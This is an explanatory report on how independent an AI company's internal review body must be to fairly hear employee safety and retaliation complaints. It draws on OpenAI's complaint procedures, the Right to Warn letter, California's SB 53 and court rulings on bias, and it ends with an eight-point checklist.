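# How independent an AI company's internal review body must be to hear complaints about the company

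## What happens when an employee complains about safety at an AI company?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They have also published safety frameworks in which they promise to run certain tests and to add safeguards or hold a model back if the results are bad. Some of the employees who run the tests and attend the launch meetings come to think that their employer has made a dangerous decision or broken one of these promises, and some of them say so.

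Employees with a safety complaint usually raise it first with someone inside the company, such as a manager, a compliance team, an executive in charge of safety or a board committee. An internal review body is any person, team or committee that a company sets up to receive, investigate or decide complaints about itself. A reporter with long experience of whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in December 2025, that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the press or legislators.

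An internal review body can read confidential test results on the day it gets a complaint, and it may be able to stop a launch before anyone is hurt. But it belongs to the company that the complaint is about, and it is hard to say how independent it must be to give a fair hearing.

### Three kinds of complaint

Employees complain about three different things, and a reviewer who is fit to judge one may be badly placed to judge another.

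The broadest complaint is that a model or a decision is unsafe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Such a dispute can arise without anyone breaking a rule, because competent engineers can disagree in good faith about how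 large a risk is and whether it is worth taking. A reviewer therefore needs technical knowledge to hear this kind of complaint.

A complaint that someone broke a law or the company's own safety policy is narrower, because an investigator can compare what happened with a written rule. For example, the investigator might check whether the policy required a test and whether the team ran it. Someone with no opinion about AI risk could answer much of this from logs and emails.

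A safety complaint may be about danger or about rule-breaking, and companies do not always keep the two apart. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies is misconduct, and a credible report of misconduct goes to an investigation team. But the policy lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's safety framework, separately as an AI safety concern, and describes the review of such concerns as something other than a formal investigation. The same missed test could fall under either heading, depending on whether someone meant to miss it. This distinction is awkward to apply because intention is hard to establish before anyone has investigated.

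A retaliation complaint alleges that the company dismissed, demoted or otherwise harmed someone for raising a concern, so deciding it requires establishing the company's motive. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the company said an investigation had found that they violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluation firm that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. The dispute is over why OpenAI dismissed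 the three, and the company probably holds much of the evidence.

A retaliation complaint can also be valid when the safety complaint behind it was wrong. An engineer may have misjudged a risk and still have lost their job for mentioning it. On paper, OpenAI's policy allows for this by protecting anyone who reasonably believed that something was wrong.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and no company or person in it is real.

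An AI developer has promised in its safety framework to run a ten-day test of whether each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. With a launch date approaching, project managers stop the test on the fourth day. It has found nothing alarming so far, and the company's safety officer approves the launch. The engineer running the test thinks the remaining six days would have covered the hardest tasks, and decides to report that the company cut a required test short. Under the company's procedure, her report goes to the safety officer who approved the launch.

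An employee on the testing team might complain mainly that the company broke its own policy. She might also complain that the model is dangerous, though she cannot know this because nobody finished testing it. If her manager takes her off the team a month later, she may have a retaliation complaint as well.

The arrangement can fail even if everyone is honest. The officer may sincerely believe that four days were enough, which is presumably why he approved the launch. But he now has to decide whether his own approval was a mistake, and he will read her report while still remembering his reasons for giving it.

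### The six stages

A complaint passes through up to six stages. Companies name them differently and sometimes merge or skip them, but someone has to do the work of each stage for the complaint to get a full hearing.

| Stage | The task | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Taking in the report and protecting the identity of the person who made it | Manager, compliance or legal team, named safety officer, public authority |
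| Triage | Settling what kind of complaint it is, how urgent it is and who should handle it | Compliance or legal team, named safety officer |
| Investigation | Collecting documents and interviewing witnesses | Compliance, legal or security staff, outside investigator, public authority |
| Decision | Ruling on whether the complaint is right | Manager, named safety officer, board committee, court or other public authority |
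| Remedy | Putting matters right, for example by repeating a test, delaying a launch or reinstating an employee | Management, board committee, court |
| Appeal | Looking again at the decision, through someone who did not make it | Board committee, outside adjudicator, court |

Independence means freedom from the control of the party being judged, which depends largely on who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewer. A process can be independent at one stage but not the next. Suppose the company in the invented example sees the problem and hires an outside law firm, which has no stake in the launch, to investigate. If the safety officer still handles triage, he can write the firm's instructions. He may ask it whether the test results were accurate, when the engineer's complaint was that half the results do not exist. Or the firm may get the right question and find that she was correct, but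 report to the officer, who decides the lapse was minor. Either way, the company can truthfully announce that it commissioned an independent investigation, even though the officer controlled part of the process.

When OpenAI receives a misconduct report, its policy calls for a check for conflicts of interest before anyone takes the case. That is a real safeguard when the case is assigned, but the investigator later takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", so a manager has a say in what the company does about them. The main text of the policy doesn't provide for an appeal.

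Triage probably deserves more suspicion than it gets. A complaint that the first reader classes as a mere difference of opinion may leave almost no record, whereas even a biased investigation leaves a file that somebody can reopen later. OpenAI's compliance team, working with subject experts, may conclude that an AI safety concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, and may take it no further. Often that will be correct, but the engineer in the example would want to know who counted as appropriate.

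The main practical argument for having a competent review body inside the company, however good the outside ones are, is that it can act sooner. A dismissed employee still benefits if a court awards them money two years after the event, but an order to finish a safety test is much less useful once the public has been using the model for two years.

OpenAI's policy lets employees report to a public authority at any time, without going through the internal stages first or telling the company. It lists the California Attorney General's hotline as one option. The internal route still matters a great deal because of the unusual position of AI companies.

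### Why the stakes differ from ordinary workplace complaints

A warehouse worker who reports a locked fire exit can show an inspector the door, but an AI engineer's evidence is a log on her employer's servers, about a model that perhaps nobody outside the company has used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, observes that most of what the public learns about developers' practices comes from what developers choose to disclose. It cites a 2024 index in which the major developers scored 31 per cent on average for openness about how they reduce risks. The situation was fundamentally the same in November 2026, when *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted that developers write most of their required disclosures themselves and that California does not require them to be audited.

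Much of the conduct in question also happens before there is a product to inspect. Companies use their models internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) they may have strong commercial reasons to keep the most advanced ones in-house permanently. Trade secrecy and copyright law can then hinder disclosure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as a reason to rely on whistleblowers, who have proved especially useful in other fields where insiders know far more than outsiders. The secrecy also means that if an internal review body wrongly dismisses a complaint, there may be no customer, inspector or journalist who could notice.

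The second difference is that the conduct may be legal. Whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing, mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may create a clear risk but break no existing law.

That was written in June 2025, and California has since narrowed the gap. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer does not, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So if the company in the invented example is large enough and its published framework includes the ten-day test, the managers who stopped the test may have caused the company to break state law.

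Many safety complaints fall outside the law. The company can lawfully rewrite its framework to require a four-day test if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. An engineer who thinks the framework was too weak from the start has no violation to report. The law could still protect her for reporting a danger, but only a specific and substantial one that comes from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Its special protections also cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that rules built around public health might not clearly cover newer concerns, such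 as the power of AI systems to persuade people. The company's own review body may be the only one with a clear basis for hearing a concern of that sort.

The third difference is money. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which can be worth far more than a salary. Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a dismissal may cost them large future payouts. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, recalls that the company threatened to cancel equity that departing employees had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise it. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he calls this a powerful incentive to keep quiet.

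Employees who hold equity can feel pressure to keep quiet about safety even if nobody threatens them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats a launch, or a rise in the company's market value, as a possible collective reward that makes employees more likely to censor themselves. An engineer who delays a launch may cost colleagues money. Confidentiality agreements add to the pressure, because staff may not know what they can safely tell an outside reviewer. Equity can also influence the people who hear complaints. Anthropic is now a listed company, and if a listed developer pays its reviewers in shares, a finding that it launched a model before finishing a test could lower the value of those shares.

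### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known call for AI employees to have somewhere else to take their complaints is the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, six of them anonymously. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

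The signatories argued that the companies hold information outsiders lack and have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They did not expect special corporate governance structures to be enough to change this, which directly challenges the idea of an internal review body.

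"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies for four commitments. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They should support a culture of open criticism. They should provide a verifiably anonymous process for employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". They should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

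The last two form a bargain. Executives worry, with some reason, that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. They claimed the freedom to go to the public until such a process exists.

Saunders, one of the thirteen, said the process should have three recipients because a company's leaders have an incentive to play down problems. A concern should reach the board and outsiders at the same time so that someone without a conflict of interest can assess it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing report quiet. The officer in the invented example is in much the same position, and the report is also about him.

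The letter does not define an "appropriate independent organization". Saunders suggested that the company should have no way to reward the organization for silence, that the organization should be bound to protect what it learns, and that it should have enough standing for people to listen if it said publicly, without details, that a company was behaving irresponsibly.

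## When does a reviewer count as independent?

Judges have had to define independence more precisely than the "Right to Warn" letter did, because people who lose a case often argue that the decision-maker was on the other side. Judges start from an old rule that nobody may judge their own case.

English courts applied the rule even when a judge had only a little money at stake. According to the US Supreme Court's history of the rule in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), two justices of the peace could order a pauper's removal from a parish, but the order was unlawful if one of them lived there. Residents paid a tax to support the local poor, so that justice stood to save a little money from the removal.

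*The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) describes the rule as one of two pillars of natural justice, the basic fairness that common-law courts expect of officials. The other is the right to a hearing, and a reviewer can satisfy one without satisfying the other. In the invented example, the safety officer could interview the engineer for three hours and answer every point she made, and she could still object that he was reviewing his own approval.

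The public-law tests in this section are useful measures of independence because judges developed them by examining real arrangements and asking which ones a reasonable person could trust. They do not bind a private company's internal process. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people who face a criminal charge or a dispute over their civil rights the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, and the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts US states. An AI company that lets an executive review his own decision violates neither.

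The cases below need some adapting, because most of the people in them were accused of something and feared a reviewer biased towards finding them guilty. An employee with a safety complaint fears instead that the reviewer will be biased towards clearing the company. The same reasoning applies to both kinds of bias, and it also protects a manager whom an employee has wrongly accused.

### Independence and impartiality

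Independence depends on who controls the reviewer, and impartiality on the reviewer's attitude to the case. A judge appointed for life may still dislike one of the parties, and a compliance officer whom the chief executive could dismiss at any time may still be fair.

Courts also distinguish actual bias, where the reviewer favours one side, from apparent bias, where the circumstances would make a fair observer think so. Actual bias is very hard to prove, since few people admit to it and many do not notice it in themselves. A court can set a decision aside for apparent bias without finding that the decision-maker was dishonest. The best-known justification, from an English judgment of 1924 quoted in a Local Government Lawyer case report, is that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

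The most useful list of what makes a body independent comes from a British court martial. In 1990 Alexander Findlay, a soldier who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder after fighting in the Falklands, held members of his own unit at pistol point. He pleaded guilty, then complained that the military court that sentenced him was not independent. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Findlay v. The United Kingdom* (1997), looked at four things:

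- how the members got their posts
- how long their term of office was
- what protected them from outside pressure
- whether the body appeared independent

The court martial fell short on independence because of the convening officer's role. He decided the charges and appointed the court's members and the prosecuting and defending officers. Every member was junior to him, and many were under his command. He could dissolve the court before or during the trial. Its decision had no effect until he confirmed it, and he could change the sentence. The European court held that Findlay's doubts about the court martial's independence were objectively justified, despite the oath its members had sworn. It did so without finding that anyone had put pressure on the members or that they had yielded to it.

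The power to confirm an outcome is easy to overlook in a company's procedure because it comes at the end and can look like administration. The European court treated a body as a tribunal only if it could give a binding decision that no outside authority could alter. Under OpenAI's policy, an investigator must agree the outcome with a manager and so does not have that power.

Parliament had changed the system before the court ruled. The Armed Forces Act 1996 abolished the convening officer's post and divided the work. A senior officer would decide whether to refer a case, military lawyers would choose the charges and prosecute, and separate administrators would select the court's members, who could not be under the senior officer's command. A company could copy this division fairly easily by having different people triage complaints, investigate them and choose who decides them.

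A power to interfere with a reviewer can compromise the reviewer's independence even if nobody uses it. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a man appealed to a planning inspector against an order to demolish two buildings on his land. The inspector had a duty to exercise independent judgment, but the government minister responsible for planning could take any case away from an inspector at any time. The government argued that ministers did so only in exceptional cases. The European Court of Human Rights held that the mere existence of the power deprived the inspector of the appearance of independence, because the minister's own policies might be at issue. By that standard, if a company's chief executive can overrule its compliance team, the fact that this has never happened does little to show that the team is independent.

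### The fair-minded observer

The employee and the company will usually disagree about whether a reviewer appears biased. Under English law, the test is whether the reviewer would appear biased to an imaginary third person.

The leading case is *Porter v. Magill* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered an auditor's investigation of Westminster City Council. According to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*, the council had sold houses at discounts that cost it £31 million, and the auditor concluded that its former leader, Shirley Porter, had committed wilful misconduct. Partway through the investigation, the auditor had announced his provisional views at a televised press conference, beside a security guard and a stack of his firm's ring binders. Porter argued that this made him look biased.

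Lord Hope, one of the judges, asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer who had considered the facts "would conclude that there was a real possibility" of bias. New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), a later case summary, describes this observer as "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious", so the observer does not simply adopt the losing party's suspicions.

The auditor passed the test, although Lord Hope thought his press conference was a mistake and an exercise in self-promotion. The auditor had stressed that his views were provisional. He later cleared three people he had provisionally been inclined to find against, which is decent evidence of an open mind.

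Two parts of Lord Hope's reasoning apply well to companies. He said the auditor's assurances that he was unbiased were unhelpful, and agreed with a lower-court judge who had given them no weight. He also treated the complaining party's fears as a reason to look into the matter, but said they lost their importance once a court examined it objectively. So neither a company's assurances that its reviewers have integrity nor an employee's distrust of them can settle whether the reviewers are independent.

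The observer is a legal fiction, as Groves points out, so in practice a judge decides what this imaginary person knows and how suspicious they are. At an AI company, an informed observer would also want to know how many shares the reviewer owns, who sets the reviewer's bonus and whether the reviewer worked on the launch. Outsiders usually cannot find this out, and employees may not be able to either, so a company that wants to pass the test has to disclose enough for someone to apply it.

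### Money and other stakes

American courts are strictest about financial interests. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people accused of liquor offences anywhere in their county. The mayor of the village of North College Hill tried Tumey for possessing alcohol and fined him $100. The mayor also received $12 in costs, which he would not have received for an acquittal. Such fees had brought him $696.35 in about seven months, on top of his salary.

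The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that some mayors would never let $12 affect their judgment, but held that a procedure is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him, and even though he had received the minimum fine.

The judgment had a second ground, which is probably more important for AI companies. Half of each fine went to the village, and the mayor was responsible for its finances. He had said he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money. So he would have had a motive to convict even on a fixed salary. An executive who owns no shares but has to release new models on schedule is in a similar position when a complaint might delay a release.

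The court did not object to every small interest. It discussed an older case from Charleston, South Carolina, in which a city judge, as a citizen, had a tiny share in a $20 fine payable to the city. The judges there thought the interest too slight to prejudice anyone. So for a reviewer with equity, the amount matters. Suppose a reviewer holds $5 million of shares and expects a finding against the company to lower the price by 1 per cent. Upholding the complaint would cost the reviewer $50,000, which is hard to call trivial.

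Even if all its staff hold shares, an AI company can find a reviewer without a stake by hiring from outside. Courts have sometimes let a judge with an interest hear a case because every possible judge had the same interest, but the Supreme Court noted that Ohio had other judges who could have tried Tumey.

A stake need not be a payment. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), another US Supreme Court case, concerned a $50 million verdict against a coal company. Justice Benjamin of West Virginia's highest court heard the appeal even though the company's chairman, Don Blankenship, had supported his election campaign. Benjamin found no sign of bias in himself, refused three times to withdraw and twice joined rulings that reversed the verdict. The Supreme Court held that he should have withdrawn. The case shows the risk of using reviewers who owe their position to someone with an interest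 in the case, and of letting them rule on their own recusal.

### Investigating and deciding

American courts generally allow the person who investigates a complaint to decide it too. In a small company, that person may be the only one qualified to do so, but an investigator who has spent weeks building a theory of what happened can find it hard to give that theory up.

Wisconsin's medical licensing board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, ruling that the board could not fairly judge charges it had investigated itself. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest, and said that anyone who objected to a combination of roles had to show a serious risk of bias under "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness".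 It noted that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial.

Withrow v. Larkin gives some support to companies that let the same people investigate a complaint and decide it. But Larkin could attend the investigative hearings with his lawyer and would have been able to answer the evidence at the later hearing, whereas an employee may never see what an internal investigator has collected. The Supreme Court also listed situations in which the risk of bias is too high to tolerate, including when the decision-maker has a financial interest in the outcome or "has been the target of personal abuse or criticism" from a party. The second situation is close to that of a safety officer who receives a complaint about his own work.

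The same judgment allows officials whose decision has been reversed on appeal to hear the case again. An executive who reconsiders his own approval of a launch is in a different position, because a higher court has already told those officials what they got wrong, while he would have to discover his mistake unaided.

The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), it found a breach of Article 6 because one of the trial judges had earlier been the investigating judge in the same case. American law may also be getting stricter. *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) barred a judge from hearing a man's case because the judge, as a prosecutor years earlier, had approved seeking the death penalty against him. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that the ruling raises a substantial question about public agencies that both bring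 charges and decide them.

After the lower court's decision, while the dispute was still unresolved, the Wisconsin board began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and kept the other members out of it until the hearing. This takes very little extra effort, and a company with three or four trained reviewers has no obvious reason not to do the same.

### Can a later hearing repair an unfair one?

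If every internal reviewer had to meet the standards of a court, few companies could have one. European law offers a way to avoid this problem, because a later hearing before a proper court can sometimes make up for faults in an earlier one.

The European Court of Human Rights stated the rule in *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about two doctors whom a medical association had disciplined. A professional body may decide such cases without itself meeting the requirements of Article 6, as long as a court that does meet them has "full jurisdiction" to review the result. In general, that means the court can decide the matters in dispute, including questions of both fact and law.

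Review by Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation, did not make up for the lack of a public hearing in the two doctors' cases. The association's appeals council had heard the cases in private and had not announced its decisions publicly. The Court of Cassation sat in public, but it could not re-examine the facts or consider whether the punishment was out of proportion to the fault.

In *Bryan*, the English High Court's power to review the inspector's decision made up for his lack of independence, even though the court could consider only points of law. It could still overturn the decision if he had ignored something relevant, had no evidence for a finding or had drawn an irrational conclusion. The European court thought this was enough, partly because Bryan no longer disputed the basic facts and partly because the inspector had followed a careful procedure in a specialised field.

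*Begum v. Tower Hamlets* (2003) is closer to an internal complaint. A homeless woman rejected the housing that a London council had offered her, and one of the council's managers reviewed the offer and upheld it. The House of Lords accepted that the manager was not independent of the council. It still allowed the arrangement because the woman could appeal to a court on points of law, even though the manager had decided disputed facts. The ruling was generous to the council, but it concerned a welfare scheme in which a full trial of every disagreement would have used up money meant for housing. An AI company with a handful of serious complaints a year could not easily make the same argument.

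*Porter* is the most complete example of an appeal making up for the first decision-maker's lack of independence. The law required the auditor to act as investigator, prosecutor and judge, but Porter could appeal to a court with power to rehear the whole case and replace the auditor's decision with its own. The court reheard the case over 23 days.

A later review cannot always cure a lack of independence. In *Findlay* the European court held that it could not, because a person facing a serious criminal charge is entitled to a proper tribunal from the beginning. The later reviews would have given Findlay little protection anyway, because army officers conducted them in private, without giving reasons, and he was not allowed to know who they were.

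These cases suggest that an internal review body need not be fully independent if someone outside the company can reopen its decisions, including its findings of fact. An outside panel that could check only whether the company followed its own procedure would be limited in the same way as the Belgian Court of Cassation. The panel could confirm that the right executive had approved a launch, but it could not judge whether the testing was adequate.

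If an employee complains that a model due for release next week is too dangerous, an appeal may be heard too late to matter, so the first hearing needs to be more independent or the appeal needs to be very fast.

### Directors who judge fellow directors

The closest corporate equivalent comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders who think directors have harmed a company can sometimes sue them on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The board may respond by appointing a special litigation committee, a group of directors who investigate the claims against their fellow board members and recommend whether the suit should continue.

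The practice took its present form in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). William Maldonado, a shareholder, had sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. According to Quimbee's case summary, the board added two outside directors and appointed them to investigate. The Delaware Supreme Court was willing to let such a committee end a suit, but it worried that directors would sympathise with colleagues because they might one day be in the same position.

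The Delaware Supreme Court therefore created a two-step test, which LexPlug's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* sets out. The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and made a reasonable investigation. Even then, the judge may apply their own business judgment and let the suit continue. The court was still using this test in 2022. The burden of proof and the judge's second look both favour the outsider, but an employee who complains to an AI company's compliance team normally gets neither.

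The 2003 decision about Oracle, the software company, shows how closely a judge may look at personal ties. Shareholders accused four directors of selling stock when they knew the company would miss its earnings forecast. Oracle appointed a committee of two Stanford University professors who had joined the board after the sales. One of the accused directors, also a Stanford professor, had taught one of the committee members in the 1970s, and both belonged to the same research institute. Other defendants had links to Stanford through large donations.

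According to Casebriefs' *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, the committee argued that its members had tenure, so neither Stanford nor the defendants could punish them. They had a strong case on pay and job security, but the judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the suit. He held in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* that the company had not proved the committee's independence, because friendship and institutional loyalty can affect people who have no money at stake. It would be awkward for a committee member to accuse a colleague of insider trading and then meet him at the institute.

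AI researchers often share former employers, supervisors and friends. If Strine was right, a company cannot make a reviewer independent merely by choosing someone who owns no shares. But his standard may be too strict for general use, since excluding everyone with professional ties to the people involved could leave only reviewers who do not understand the technology. A test that looks for close ties to the particular people in the complaint seems more workable.

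Oracle's defeat was unusual, because judges rarely deny a committee's request to end a suit (Dallum, 2009). Committees also rarely side with the shareholder, though one did in a later Oracle case that the legal blog Delaware Litigation reported in 2019. Many shareholder suits may be weak, so these patterns do not prove that the committees are biased. But a body that nearly always reaches the result its colleagues want will have trouble persuading anyone else that it is independent, even if it is usually right.

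### How much difference does a stake make?

The following calculation is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a reviewer has read the evidence and thinks a complaint has probability *p* of being right. Upholding a wrong complaint and rejecting a right one each count as a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* for upholding and *p* for rejecting, so a neutral reviewer upholds the complaint when *p* is above 0.5.

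Now suppose that upholding costs the reviewer an extra amount *k*, whether the complaint is right or wrong. This could be a fall in the value of the reviewer's shares, the anger of a chief executive or the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. The reviewer will uphold only when 1 − *p* + *k* is less than *p*, which means:

*p* > (1 + *k*) / 2

If *k* is 0.4, the threshold for upholding a complaint rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Given 100 complaints, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the neutral reviewer upholds them all and makes about 40 mistakes, while the reviewer with a stake rejects them all and makes about 60. If *k* reaches 1, the reviewer with a stake never upholds a complaint, however good the evidence.

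This reviewer reads the evidence honestly and wants to get the answer right, but also has something to lose. Because *k* is hard to measure and a conscientious person may correct for it, it makes sense to ask whether the stake could tempt an average person, as the judges did in *Tumey v. Ohio*.

Most of the harm falls on complaints with middling evidence. If a log shows that a required test never ran, *p* may be 0.95 and both reviewers will uphold the complaint. The evidence is rarely that clear about whether a model is too dangerous to release or why a manager dismissed someone. A company with a somewhat biased compliance team may therefore handle complaints about rule-breaking quite well and still fail employees who complain about danger or retaliation. Better evidence can partly make up for a lack of independence, because it moves *p* away from the middle.

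A stake can also make a reviewer more likely to uphold complaints. An outside reviewer who would gain publicity from finding fault might have a *k* of −0.4, and would uphold any complaint with more than a 30 per cent chance of being right. The two mistakes are often not equally harmful. If wrongly rejecting a complaint did three times as much harm as wrongly upholding one, a neutral reviewer would uphold any complaint with more than a 25 per cent chance of being right, and a reviewer with a *k* of 0.4 would uphold any with more than a 35 per cent chance.

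### A checklist

The cases and the calculation suggest eight questions to ask about any internal review body. Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer alone can make a body untrustworthy, as the minister's power over planning inspectors did, and a strong right of appeal can make up for several bad answers.

| Point | What to find out | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
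| Appointment | Who chooses the reviewer, and for how long? | The executive whose decision is in question picks someone for each case |
| Removal | Who can dismiss the reviewer or take a case away? | Management can do so at will, even if it never has |
| Pay and equity | What would the reviewer gain or lose by finding against the company? | The reviewer has a large shareholding, or a bonus that depends on launches |
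| Reporting line | Whom does the reviewer answer to? | The reviewer works under someone named in the complaint |
| Access to evidence | Can the reviewer get logs, documents and witnesses without asking permission? | The team under review selects the material |
| Power to decide | Does the reviewer's decision take effect by itself? | A manager can change it or ignore it |
| Publication | Who sees the decision and the reasons for it? | Only management does, and the employee never learns why she lost |
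| Appeal | Who can reopen the case, and can they look at the facts again? | Nobody can, or only someone who checks whether the company followed its procedure |

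## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers handle complaints now?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for handling safety complaints, although Anthropic's is only partial. OpenAI gives most of the work to its Compliance department, while Anthropic gives it to executives, starting with the one who runs its safety policy. Both companies explain clearly how to submit a complaint but say much less about who decides whether it is right.

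### Misconduct reports at OpenAI

The latest version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* dates from 12 January 2026. An employee who suspects misconduct can go to a manager, Compliance, HR, the legal team, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The case then goes through seven steps:

1. OpenAI acknowledges the report, normally within two business days.
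2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case. A credible allegation goes to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
3. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or "the appropriate team" tries to determine whether someone broke the law or a company policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR, then takes them to a manager to agree the outcome and any discipline.
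6. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, it gives an update within 30 days of the report.
7. After some kinds of case, including retaliation complaints, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

This process is sensible for ordinary misconduct. If an engineer reports that a colleague has been taking bribes from a supplier, the colleague's manager probably wants to know the truth and has to be involved in any dismissal anyway.

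The manager's role is harder to defend when the complaint is about a decision that management wanted. The policy's phrase "alignment on outcome" could mean that the manager helps to decide only the consequences, after the investigator has ruled on the facts, or that the manager also helps to decide the finding itself. Even on the narrower reading, an employee who wants the company to finish a safety test gains little from a finding that nobody acts on. OpenAI promises a conflict check before it assigns the investigation, but doesn't promise another when it chooses the manager.

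The board has a limited role. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. OpenAI's three-page policy from October 2024 was slightly firmer because it described a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to that committee. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI company insiders, also found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says OpenAI may have such a route in practice even though the policy doesn't include one.

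The list of misconduct creates another problem because it includes disclosing confidential information to outsiders and setting up unauthorised communication channels. An employee who complains about a launch might also discuss it with an outside researcher. The same department could then be investigating both the employee's complaint and an allegation against the employee, and OpenAI does not promise to keep the two cases separate.

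### Reviewing a concern and investigating it

OpenAI prefers employees to raise AI safety concerns during normal work, such as in research discussions and launch meetings, reasoning that people outside the project may lack the context to judge them. But employees can take a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts. It checks whether the right people are making or have made the decision, and whether they had enough information. It does not try to decide whether the employee is right about the danger. If Compliance is not satisfied, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG, a staff group that advises management on safety decisions) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC, a committee of the board). OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

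| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did someone break the law or a company policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Conflict check | Before OpenAI assigns the case | None in the policy |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Discussion with subject experts |
| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge, 30 days for an update | None in the policy |
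| Result | A finding, and an outcome agreed with a manager | The decision stays where it was, or Compliance escalates it |
| What the reporter hears | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

There are decent reasons for a lighter process. An engineer who thinks a colleague has underestimated a risk is not accusing the colleague of anything, and a formal investigation would turn a technical argument into a disciplinary matter. People might be less frank in meetings if every disagreement could lead to interviews and a search of their documents. A review can also be faster. A worried engineer would be better off if Compliance got her in front of the SSC within two days than if it ran a thorough investigation that ended after the launch.

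The phrase "sufficient information" also gives Compliance more discretion than it might seem to. In the invented example, an executive approved a launch based on four days of a ten-day test. A determined compliance officer could reasonably conclude that the executive did not have enough information to decide.

But the review assumes that a decision is acceptable if suitable people made it knowing the facts. Well-informed executives can still take an unreasonable risk, particularly when a competitor is about to release something. The review could confirm that they followed the right process without judging whether the risk was reasonable, much as the Belgian Court of Cassation could check the law but not the facts.

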